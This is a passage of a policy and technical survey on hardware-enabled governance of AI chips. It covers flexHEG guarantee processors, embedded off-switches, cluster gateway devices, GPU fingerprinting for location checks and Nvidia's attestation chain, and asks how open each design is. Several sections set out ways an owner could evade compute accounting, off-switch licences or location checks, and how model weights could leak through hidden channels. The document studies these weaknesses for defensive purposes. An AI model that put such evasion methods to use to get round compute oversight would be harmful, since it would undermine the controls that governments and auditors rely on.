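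Dalrymple (2025), who developed the original concept and goes by davidad, gave a specification without an open-source requirement in *flexHEG*, a talk on 8 February. The owner must be able to trust that the device will not leak or alter her data, whatever firmware it receives later, and the governing authority must be able to trust that it will block forbidden computations, whatever the owner does to it. The device may stop her work only under "transparently disclosed policies", and there should be no secret way to shut her down. The policies only have to be public "to a certain extent", since they may include confidential data for testing models.

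A chip with an open design could enforce a rule that only a few governments have read, and a closed chip could enforce a public rule. Davidad's specification comes closer to requiring disclosure of the rule than of the design, though an owner probably couldn't confirm that the chip has no secret controls without seeing much of the design.

Dalrymple's condition about later firmware is also very demanding. He originally envisioned rules that would limit all future rules, so that no update could ever make the chips report to an authority. Part I, which he wrote with three co-authors, concluded that early versions most likely could not do this. Someone would have to define "phoning home" or "back door" in a formal language, then write a bottom layer of firmware that enforces the definition and that nobody can ever correct. With an open design, the owner can therefore see what her chip does today.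 She could also read the next update before installing it, but if updates are compulsory, she could not refuse it. Part I suggests that using flexHEGs only for verification, with no forced updates, would best keep the spirit of the original idea.

### A small open chip beside a large closed one

Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of its AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think it wouldn't have to, because the guarantee processor can be separate, smaller, simpler and slower. Its designers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Ideally it would be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which is about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

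In their preferred arrangement, the guarantee processor is an "interlock", meaning it sits on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator. It can treat the accelerator largely as a black box, so an auditor reads the interlock's design and the accelerator's maker has to explain much less about its own product.

A guarantee processor built into the accelerator would be safer than one beside it, because signals that never leave a chip are harder to tamper with. A smuggler might also divert accelerators before anyone attaches the separate, open processor, unless the two are cryptographically paired so that neither works alone. But the more deeply a designer integrates the mechanism into the accelerator, the harder it becomes for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which the manufacturer publishes the design of a self-contained block inside the otherwise closed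 chip. The auditor would still have to consider whether the closed circuits around the block give it accurate information.

The deployment schedule also favours closed parts. Proponents of flexHEGs wanted them in large-scale use by 2027, but roughly estimated that a new mechanism built into the accelerator might need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. Reprogramming a processor that vendors already ship would be much quicker, but auditors would then have to check open firmware running on a proprietary chip, which is harder than checking a dedicated open processor.

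### Back doors in designs that anyone can read

Publication alone may not satisfy a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. Both standards were published, but readers could not see why the designers had made each choice, and a choice that looks arbitrary can hide a weakness.

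Aarne and Petrie therefore want experts from rival states to review the design together and ask for a justification of every decision. The designers would change any choice that lacks a good reason. States that are still suspicious could design a new device together from the start. Joint review takes much more work than publishing the files, because governments have to send good engineers and the original designers have to answer their questions.

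The enclosure needs this treatment most. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that code or a logic circuit meets its specification, but they have no comparable method for a casing full of sensors. Petrie and Aarne mention that a state taking part in the design might steer it towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack, and that this may be very hard to rule out with confidence.

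If rivals can't work together at all, Aarne and Petrie propose that two blocs each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, with the device locking itself if the outputs differ. The part that compares the outputs still needs protection, so each bloc could also supply an enclosure, one inside the other. They expect this to be affordable if security is cheap compared with the AI chip, so that the extra cost rises from, say, 5% to 10%. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believe the blocs aren't colluding.

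Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want enclosures that its rival can't open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that designed its rival's processors could leave in a flaw that lets it restrict the rival's chips.

Even if a design is open and well reviewed, someone could tamper with the devices during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive testing of about one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone has slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 63%. For ten altered devices, the chance is about 1%, and ten might be enough for a thief who only wants to copy one AI model. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, such as cameras in the factory, staff from each bloc on site and random assignment of devices to customers. Security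 researchers would be able to get randomly chosen devices to attack. The inspection procedures would also be public, and anyone who found a flaw in them would be paid a bounty.

### Where the openness comes late or stops

Part I describes a hypothetical path from existing products to a treaty, starting with closed technology. Companies first make their chips more secure because customers want to protect their models and because export rules push them to. A network card might serve as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. Governments then require the technology in some data centres. Manufacturers share their design documents and source code with experts on the other side only after the major powers have decided to coordinate. Those experts also take some devices apart to check whether they match what was shared.

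On this path, the most sensitive disclosure comes last and goes to the other side's experts, not necessarily to the public. The plan may well be realistic, because commercial demand pays for the early versions and a firm has little reason to open its designs for a treaty that doesn't exist. But by the time a treaty exists, the closed design may be in most large data centres, and the states would have to rely on it for a while. The report accepts this and treats the early system as a stopgap until a better one is ready. Aarne and Petrie are fairly pessimistic about adapting commercial designs, because chipmakers hurry to beat their competitors, design for milder threats than a hostile state, and sell to customers who can't judge security very well.

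Citing CNAS's December 2024 working paper on securing the AI chip supply chain, the policy advice in Part I recommends that governments create demand for the technology, which they could do by writing location checks or tamper responses into export rules, or by requiring tamper protection in the chips they buy. None of these recommendations requires an open design, so a government could follow all of them and end up with a vendor's closed product. The research advice, however, calls for an open-source guarantee processor and, "more ambitiously", for companies to open existing modules such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor, a small management processor inside its AI chips.

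Petrie and Aarne had to work from public literature on the enclosure, and they think sellers in this field commonly rely on obscurity. They could collect techniques, but they couldn't say what it would cost a state to break the best products. They describe three ways to destroy a chip when someone opens the casing: discharging capacitors into it, permanently setting thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches, and igniting a reactive powder called nanothermite on its surface. Cooling is also a serious difficulty, because a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts and the heat has to leave through a wall that no probe can enter. One suggestion is to blow air through a metal foam that has no straight path through it, while a radio sensor watches for changes in the foam's shape.

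All this is useful to an engineer starting out, but it is far from a design that somebody could build. Petrie and Aarne suggest that if an enclosure strong enough to resist a state acting openly looks promising, it might become a separate project, and that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible. This division of labour is sensible but hard to reconcile with the trust argument, because a rival state has little reason to believe a feasibility judgement based on secrets it can't see, and the enclosure is the part it can least verify for itself.

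One check would work better if its rule were secret. The guarantee processor could guess from power use, memory patterns and network traffic whether a chip is doing forbidden training. An owner who knew the exact rule could adjust the workload until it passed, while an owner who didn't would risk getting caught on the first attempt. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep such a rule secret from a state, and note that some agreements depend on the mechanism being open. They propose keeping the old logs and running each new version of the check on them. The current rule can then be public, because a later version could still catch an owner who evaded it.

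### What Part II gives in full

The most complete piece of engineering in Part II is a method for counting how much computation went into an AI model. Regulators use this number as a rough measure of what a model can do, and its usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operations. Declarations alone are easy to fake. A developer might say that 80% of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model. The interlocks would count as follows:

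1. The operator turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock picks a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. Each interlock counts the operations on its own chip.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log that lists every chip known to have contributed, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher count.

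The total behind a result is the sum of the counts in the log, which are kept separate for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With one running total, A would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for a million chips is around 30 megabytes, which is small next to the data the chips already exchange.

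Petrie and Aarne also consider how developers could cheat. A chip could send its log and then do more work before it finishes sending the data, so the log includes an allowance for this, and the interlock stops the transfer if the chip exceeds it. A harder problem is that a developer could take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as "new data", with its history erased. The interlock could require an auditor's signature for large amounts of outside data, or delay the data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a model of 10^27 operations would need ten runs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would add 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine gaps, so the added time is 27 months. Either delay would make the plan impractical for most developers in a race.

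An outside engineer could criticise this scheme or start to implement it from the text alone. The main gap is in step 2, which leaves open whether the interlock would use the chip's own performance counters, scan the code or estimate from power use.

They also give short pseudocode for approving updates. The device computes a hash of the new firmware, goes through the attached signatures, skips unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures from a list of n parties. With k = 3 and n = 5, any three parties can approve or block an update.

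An appendix on threats covers four situations: domestic regulation, checking compliance with a treaty, enforcing a treaty, and protecting AI models from theft. Under domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne expect a company to cheat with only a few trusted employees, because a larger group might include a whistleblower. When a treaty is being enforced, a state that openly breaks it could put thousands of experts to work on the chips.

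The roadmap is for an outside group with $10 million to $100 million, and it splits the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work | Open-source output specified? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years | No |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing parts, 10–40 to design a new block | Yes |
| Accurate record of the computation | About 24 person-years | No |
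| Automatic checking of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for others | No |

The estimates total between 50 and 90 person-years, not counting the work of fitting everything together. The guarantee processor would be an "IP block", a ready-made circuit design that chipmakers can build into their own products. Petrie and Aarne want it open so that outsiders can audit it and several manufacturers can use it. They suggest starting from an existing open design such as OpenTitan and, if possible, hiring attackers to test the manufactured block.

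The whole system is meant to be open source, so the other three projects may also have open outputs, but the roadmap doesn't list any among their deliverables. For the enclosure, it calls for evidence that the design is secure but doesn't specify who would see it.

The checklist shows how much more the flexHEG group disclosed from one text to the next:

| Item | Memo, August 2024 | Interim report, August 2024 | Parts I–III, April 2025 |
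|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Four layers in outline | One main design with alternatives | Several designs; full method for counting operations |
| Threat model | Sophisticated physical tampering | State attackers; abuse by governments and third parties | Four situations and six kinds of attack |
| Code and chip design files | None, and no open-source requirement | None in the report; open source required | Pseudocode for updates; open processor block planned |
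| Build and signing process | Several parties sign the rules | Owner can compile the firmware; k of n parties sign | The same signing rule; public oversight of factories |
| Physical protection details | Names of candidate techniques | Options from public literature | More options, without a finished design |
| Test results | None | Self-assessment against 18 objectives | None for a complete flexHEG |

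### Openness in other proposals

The demand for open designs seems to depend on what a mechanism is for. CNAS and Petrie's licensing paper started from export controls, where one government makes the rules and usually has jurisdiction over the chipmaker. It can send in auditors or hire people to attack the design without publishing anything. The buyer's trust helps sales, but the controls can work without it. Shavit and the flexHEG group both recommended open hardware because they had treaties in mind, where the purpose of the mechanism is to earn a rival's trust.

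The two approaches can share methods. Part I takes the term "compute accounting" from Baker and colleagues' work on verifying international agreements, which was still forthcoming in April 2025. To show that it did not train a forbidden model, a developer accounts for everything its chips did, until the declared work adds up to the data centre's full capacity. An export authority could use this method with closed chips from a vendor it trusts, but two rival states would need some reason to believe the chips' own records.

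The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later published a proposal by Ammann and Dalrymple. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* presented the technology as a way to sell chips and AI services more widely while protecting the seller's intellectual property. It recommended a "dedicated, publicly-backed, open R&D initiative". Open research is a weaker commitment than an open product, because a company could use published results to build a closed chip.

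By 2026 flexHEG had also entered the debate about open AI models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restricting models whose trained weights anyone can download. Many countries can't train their own models, and Gomes expects restrictions to push users towards channels that nobody supervises. He would put safeguards in the chips instead, including flexHEG-style attestation and limits on computation by chips that don't attest. He defends the openness of the models, but his plan would make the openness of the chips matter a great deal to the countries he wants to help. They would be running open models on foreign hardware that can block computations, and most would have no part in designing it.

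## 2024 to 2026: the code, chip designs and prototypes that were released

The flexHEG reports called for a fully open mechanism, but people working on AI governance have released many more papers than code or design files. The clearest exception is a location check from May 2026, which ran on real AI chips and came with code and data. For most other prototypes, the makers have published only short descriptions. The chip designs that are easiest to download, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are general-purpose security parts not made for AI governance.

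### Measuring a chip's power use

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues mentioned a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf components, with the AI processor accounting for most of its cost. They didn't expect it to meet all of their security requirements, but they wanted to give other researchers a starting point and linked to a website with more information. Six web searches found neither the website nor the code. The files may still exist, but anyone who wants to build on them would probably have to ask the makers.

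In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne briefly mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, as an example of a guarantee processor added externally to a finished accelerator. They did not name its maker, give results or link to code. It could be the 2024 device or a different one.

The usual way to estimate the computation in a training run shows why power is worth measuring:

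C = N × t × p × u

N is the number of chips, t is the time they ran, p is a chip's peak operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak it reached. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40%. The total is about 10^24 operations. An inspector can count the chips and the days, but the developer could claim a utilisation of 20% and halve the total. Busy chips draw more power, so a power meter would make it harder to understate utilisation. Petrie and Aarne think such readings are difficult to fake without physical modifications, and could also help identify the kind of work a chip is doing.

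*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* describes an estimator of this kind, which adds power monitoring and live utilisation data to the formula. The Jetson is a small board for robots and similar devices, so the method may not work on a data-centre accelerator. The post also cites work by Chaudhuri and colleagues, who used heat and power readings to extract information about a model's weights during training. A good enough meter could therefore reveal to an inspector the trade secrets it was supposed to protect, so the developer would have reason to keep the readings private even if the meter's code were open.

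### Enclosures and self-destruction

The company TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says that its product prevents modifications at the scale of nanometres and stops attackers from disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. If the enclosure works, it would fill one of the largest gaps in the flexHEG proposal, but outsiders can't test these claims from an advertisement.

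Another team describes its work in an undated entry in PL Network, a directory of technology projects. It is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that could enforce rules such as export controls, and has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The entry doesn't link to any design files, and an auditor can learn much less from a demonstration than from a circuit diagram.

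The most detailed public results concern destroying the chip, the last step of a tamper response. Sencan (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported tests on an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre accelerator. The tests used small commercial explosives, which are cheap and well tested, instead of custom materials such as nanothermite. A licensed firm handled the explosives, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the work.

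Sencan published the failures as well as the successes. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. Sencan concluded in the talk that the method is reliable when the parts are properly placed. However, each test used a different arrangement, so the results show that the method can destroy a chip but are little guide to how often it would. Sencan left two problems to future work: connecting the charge to tamper sensors, and building a container that makes the device safe to ship and handle.

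### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

In September 2025 Petrie proposed a chip that needs no enclosure to keep its licence check safe. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* starts from a weakness in his own firmware design of 2024, where an attacker who defeats one check gets the whole chip. The new design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator, and each works as follows:

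1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, and the part of the chip it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to whoever authorises its use, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, and adds to its allowance.
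5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until it gets another licence.

Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip, such as some of the addition circuits or a switch that routes data. If a few of these parts stop, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker therefore has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

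Imagine that an attacker can fool any one block 99% of the time by disturbing its voltage, and needs to fool 1,000 of them at once. If the attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one time in 23,000. The independence matters a great deal here. A mistake in the signature-checking circuit would be in every block that uses it, and a stolen signing key would produce valid licences for them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs in each chip and requiring several parties to approve a licence.

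Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry the owners of data centres with no outside connection, since data that looks random could hide other information.

In the main design, the block stores no secret. An attacker who photographs every transistor finds a public key, which cannot be used to sign licences. Publishing the circuit would therefore do little harm, unlike publishing the sensor layout of an enclosure. Petrie didn't include circuit files in the paper or link to any. His size estimate relies on compact circuits that other researchers had already described.

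A reader can still check some of the reasoning. One variant uses 10,000 stored secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, instead of cryptography. Each nonce selects 50 of them. After 100 monthly licences an attacker knows at most half of the bits, and Petrie estimates that guessing the remaining 25 or so would take about a year at one guess per second. That estimate holds only if the attacker keeps working on the same nonce. If she can request a new one for every guess, she gets each bit right three times out of four, because she knows half of them and guesses half of the rest correctly. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.75^50, so she needs about 1.8 million attempts on average, or three weeks at one per second. In practice random licences would overlap and reveal fewer bits, which raises the average to about two years. Publishing an early design helps to find problems like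 this one, which a designer could easily fix by using more secret bits.

Publishing the security block would not be enough for a full audit. Petrie wants auditors to examine the physical layout of the whole chip to confirm that no useful computation can bypass the blocks. The flexHEG group wanted a small open processor so that vendors could keep the rest of the accelerator secret, but embedded off-switches are spread throughout the part that vendors want to hide.

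### Watching the data centre's cables

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed leaving the chips alone and monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their "Secure Gateway Device" does three things:

1. It overwrites the free fields in each packet of data with random numbers and evens out the timing, because an owner could use either to hide a message.
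2. It hashes the contents of the packets. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the contents.
3. The inspector later picks a hash, and the owner sends the matching data to a separate facility. The facility reruns the work and compares the result with the hash.

If enough of these checks succeed, the inspector can conclude that the declared work left the chips little capacity for anything else.

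Either side could use the random numbers to send secret messages, so both contribute to them, and each must commit to its number before seeing the other's. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without using a processor, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector. Each side can then check the device with its own equipment, without having to agree on a processor that both trust.

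This weakens one of the main arguments for open hardware. The flexHEG group needed an open guarantee processor largely because rival states would have to trust the same one. Cankaya and colleagues think an open design would add protection, but they don't depend on it. They do expect the device's specification to be fully open source, which would show the owner which data each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or piece of a word), and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. An owner who didn't know this boundary couldn't produce the right data when the inspector asked for it.

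No such device existed when they published. They expected a small team of engineers to build a demonstration in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. The remaining weakness is that a model's answers can contain hidden messages, perhaps at tens of megabits a second for a large cluster. At 20 megabits a second, a terabyte of model weights would leak in under five days.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a high-level reference architecture and asks readers to attack it on paper before anyone does so in a laboratory. Lucid Computing's plan, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, lists a working demonstrator with 16 H100s, a tool that estimates computation from power use, vulnerability reports, an open-source reference architecture, and prototypes of a server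 control module and a network card. Petrie and Aarne included the module and the card among the places where they suggested putting a guarantee processor.

Listing these outputs doesn't establish that outsiders can get them, and an open architecture may not include open firmware or circuit files. If all of them are available, Lucid's package will be the most complete in the field. Lucid says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

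### Location checks and the inventory so far

Location checks need less new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that chipmakers add a delay-based check through a firmware update. American export officials could then periodically ask owners to have their chips contact the nearest landmark server. A third party can't supply this update, because the chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

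Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, avoided the problem by using ordinary software that identifies a chip by small differences in how it behaves instead of by a secret key. They could test this on rented accelerators without Nvidia's help, which may be partly why they have code to show.

The table lists the governance work by its latest dated trace. A blank licence means that the maker's description does not name one.

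| Date | Work | What is public | Licence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Proof of concept by Petrie and colleagues | A description; searches found no website or code | Described as fully open source | Off-the-shelf AI processor |
| April 2025 | Power-measurement prototype mentioned by Petrie and Aarne | Brief mentions | | Not named |
| August 2025 | Destruction tests by Sencan | Method and results | | Nvidia P100 |
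| September 2025 | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | Paper design, with no link to circuit files | | None |
| April 2026 | Gateway device by Cankaya and colleagues | Paper design | Open specification planned | None |
| May 2026 | Chip fingerprinting by Tee and Happel | Paper, with a link to code and data | | 24 Nvidia H200s |
| Undated | Prototypes in PL Network | A description | "Open" designs intended | Not named |
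| Undated | Testbed by Lucid Computing | A list of outputs | Open-source architecture listed | 16 Nvidia H100s listed |

### OpenTitan, Caliptra and TROPIC01

Ansari notes that the flexHEG group recommends building a guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that the public can audit the logic. Both are roots of trust whose circuit descriptions and firmware anyone can download, use, change and sell under the Apache 2.0 licence.

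OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Google and several partners announced it in 2019, and the British nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. The public files include tests and documentation as well as the design, which an engineer can run in simulation or load onto an FPGA. Caliptra, which dates from 2022, is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator.

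TROPIC01 is a finished chip. Tropic Square publishes its documentation and the software that other devices use to communicate with it. The company has also promised design details, which would help an auditor, but permission to read them wouldn't necessarily include permission to manufacture the chip.

| Part | What is open | What stays closed or depends on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Circuit descriptions, firmware, tests | The foundry's manufacturing data, the final layout, memory blocks, the real analogue circuits, signing keys |
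| Caliptra | Circuit descriptions, start-up code, firmware | The rest of the chip around it, its layout, its fuses and memories, signing keys |
| TROPIC01 | Documentation and driver software; design details promised | The foundry's manufacturing data, signing keys |

The signing keys have to stay secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows, but the missing analogue circuits are a more serious gap. They handle continuous quantities such as voltage and temperature, and include the sensors meant to detect voltage attacks. OpenTitan's public files contain stand-ins for these circuits that are good enough for simulation. An auditor can therefore read how the chip responds to a sensor's alarm, but can't tell how well the sensor on a particular manufacturer's chip detects an attack.

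The missing layout also makes it harder to compare a finished chip with the public design. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex, and Dorschel's team designed a back door for Ibex that their microscope images would not have revealed. This doesn't mean OpenTitan chips have one, but a reader of the open files would still need other evidence about the manufactured chip.

A root of trust such as OpenTitan could hold the keys and approve updates in a guarantee processor, but someone would have to add much faster circuits to check the AI work, and to write the software that decides whether a rule has been broken. OpenTitan's processor runs at about 100 million cycles a second, while a guarantee processor would ideally keep up with one of a Blackwell chip's main units, which can do roughly ten trillion operations a second. Ansari reported in April 2026 that there was no prototype of a system in which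 several parties give cryptographic approval before a training run starts.

Nvidia's accelerators already contain 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, according to a report that Petrie and Aarne cite. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor can run. Anyone may design a processor that follows it, but Nvidia can still keep its own circuits secret. An auditor who knows that a chip uses RISC-V therefore knows very little about whether its design is open.

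### Software that records a training run

Two start-ups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have built software that records how a model was made. It is easier to deploy than new hardware because it uses the security features of existing processors.

Mithril announced AICert in 2023 and has released its code under the Apache 2.0 licence. AICert runs a training job on a cloud machine with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records hashes of the software the machine loads. It then issues a certificate that links the finished model to the code and data used to train it. A buyer can use the certificate to check where a model came from, but must examine the data separately to judge its quality. Because the code is public, the buyer can also look for ways someone could obtain a certificate dishonestly.

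EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute, a commercial product, with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024, and explains its approach in a white paper. As Petrie and Aarne summarise it, keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software the machine loads at startup. They also sign a temporary session key, which then signs any code or data the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check that they match the signatures. Readers can judge from the white paper whether the method is sensible, but not whether EQTY implemented it correctly.

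Verifiable Compute relies on more advanced hardware than the other product does, because the AI chip itself signs part of the record, but that hardware is harder for outsiders to inspect. Both products still require trust in the companies that made the processors and hold the processors' keys, although Nvidia has published some of its attestation code.

Petrie and Aarne mention two further limits that apply to all software of this kind. The developer can run other software that keeps no record, so the method can support a claim about a particular model but can't stop a forbidden one. If the auditor needs the full logs, the developer also has to reveal the code and the data. They suggest automating the check inside the protected area, so that only a certificate comes out. The same checks could later move to a guarantee processor, so this software is a cheap way to develop them.

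### What a sceptic can check in the fingerprinting prototype

Tee and Happel's location check is the most complete governance prototype in the inventory, since it has a full description, code, data and results from current AI chips. An owner might defeat a delay-based check by extracting the chip's secret key, leaving a decoy with the key in the permitted country, and moving the real chip elsewhere. Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, so Tee and Happel looked for an identity that is harder to copy than a key.

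The paper describes the architecture in enough detail for a sceptical engineer to check it. The program makes the many processing units on an H200 race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which unit gets there first. The program repeats the race many times, with random delays that depend on a number called the seed, and the sequence of results is the chip's fingerprint for that seed. Before the chip is sold, a trusted party records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a server sends the chip one of these seeds, compares the answer with the record, and uses the response time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The server never repeats a seed, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

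She can also read the **threat model**, but she can't confirm that the system meets it. The scheme is secure only if nobody can simulate a chip, predict its answers, or run the program faster than expected. Tee and Happel don't claim to have shown this, and say that doing so would take several rounds of red-teaming, in which inside knowledge of the chips would help a lot. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has beaten all the known ones might still be caught by one they haven't seen. These extra programs would be secret at first, much like Shavit's inspection tests, although the main program is public. But someone would have to run each secret program on every chip before its sale, to record a fingerprint that the chip's later answer could be compared with.

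Tee and Happel print a simplified version of the program and link to a repository for the rest, which they say is essential for reaching the reported accuracy. The paper doesn't name a licence, so an engineer would need to check for one before reusing the code. There are no chip design files, because the H200 is Nvidia's product. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of what happens inside the chip, so an engineer can read all of the code without learning exactly why it works.

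There isn't much to check under **build and signing process**. The prototype is ordinary software that she can compile herself, and the fingerprint replaces the chip's signature. In a real deployment, the unused seeds and recorded fingerprints would have to be kept secret, because anyone who stole them could prepare the right answers in advance. Tee and Happel don't specify who would store them or how.

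**Physical protection details** are absent because the prototype has no enclosure or sensors. The hope is that a fingerprint makes such protections less necessary. Testing this would require physically attacking a chip to see whether its fingerprint can be copied, which nobody has reported doing.

The test results are the easiest item to verify. Tee and Happel ran the program 10 times with each of two seeds on 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). An engineer can recalculate these figures from the published data or repeat the experiment on other chips. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so all 480 take about 23 minutes of computing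 time.

The results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The program always picked the closest match among 24 registered chips, and Tee and Happel did not test how it would treat an unregistered one. They also have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a change in temperature. This matters for every chip in their scheme, because each one is shipped after it is registered.

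The experiment tested identification but not location, and combining the two may be difficult. The server measures the signal's travel time plus the 2.9 seconds the program takes to run. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, would shorten the total by 29 milliseconds. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could travel an extra 2,900 kilometres in each direction in that time. The round-trip delays to Osaka that IAPS measured from Shanghai and Tokyo differ by about 39 milliseconds, so a speed-up of less than 1.4% would hide a move from one city to the other.

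## 2023 to 2026: what chip vendors disclose about attestation and location checks

Tee and Happel identified chips by their quirks to avoid depending on a secret key. Most other proposals depend on one, so they also need an attestation system that only the chip's manufacturer can build. The proposals mostly use Nvidia's chips as examples. Nvidia has published enough for customers to use attestation on its graphics processing units (GPUs), but outsiders still can't read most of the firmware that the attestation identifies.

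### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Confidential computing on a GPU also depends on the server's main processor, where Intel or AMD technology protects the virtual machine that runs the customer's software. The GPU extends this protected area. Before the customer sends the GPU any private data, a program called the verifier checks that the GPU is genuine.

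Nvidia describes this system only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest by experimenting on an H100 at IBM and Ohio State University. The process goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into fuses in the GPU. It also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU.
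2. When the GPU starts, several small processors inside it load firmware, and every piece needs a valid signature. The GPU measures the firmware by hashing it, and mixes the measurements with its fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has lost its validity.
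4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a report. The GPU includes the number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one, and signs the report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The verifier downloads a signed list of reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch is a failure. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start confidential work.

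The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, so it doesn't show what AI job the GPU is running. For that, a remote party also needs a report from the main processor about the software in the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two reports are used together on a machine with an Intel processor. The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, the GPU signs its own report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence passes verification.

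An auditor checking a claim about a training run would therefore have to trust two manufacturers. She would learn only which software the machine loaded at launch, and would need other records for anything loaded later. EQTY Lab's software is meant to supply those records.

### What is open at each step

Nvidia has opened mostly code that runs on the customer's own machine, and has kept closed what runs inside the GPU.

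| Part | What outsiders can read | What only Nvidia can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier software | Source code, in a collection called nvTrust | The servers that the verifier consults |
| Driver | Source code of the kernel modules, which connect the GPU to the operating system | Source code of the parts that AI programs call directly |
| GPU System Processor firmware | Signed binary files that come with the driver | Source code and signing key |
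| Boot code | The order of the checks, from a forum post, talks and patents | The permanent code in the chip |
| Key provisioning | The certificates and who signs which | What happens to the keys in the factory |
| Reference values | Signed lists of hashes | Which hashes go on the list, and the source code behind them |

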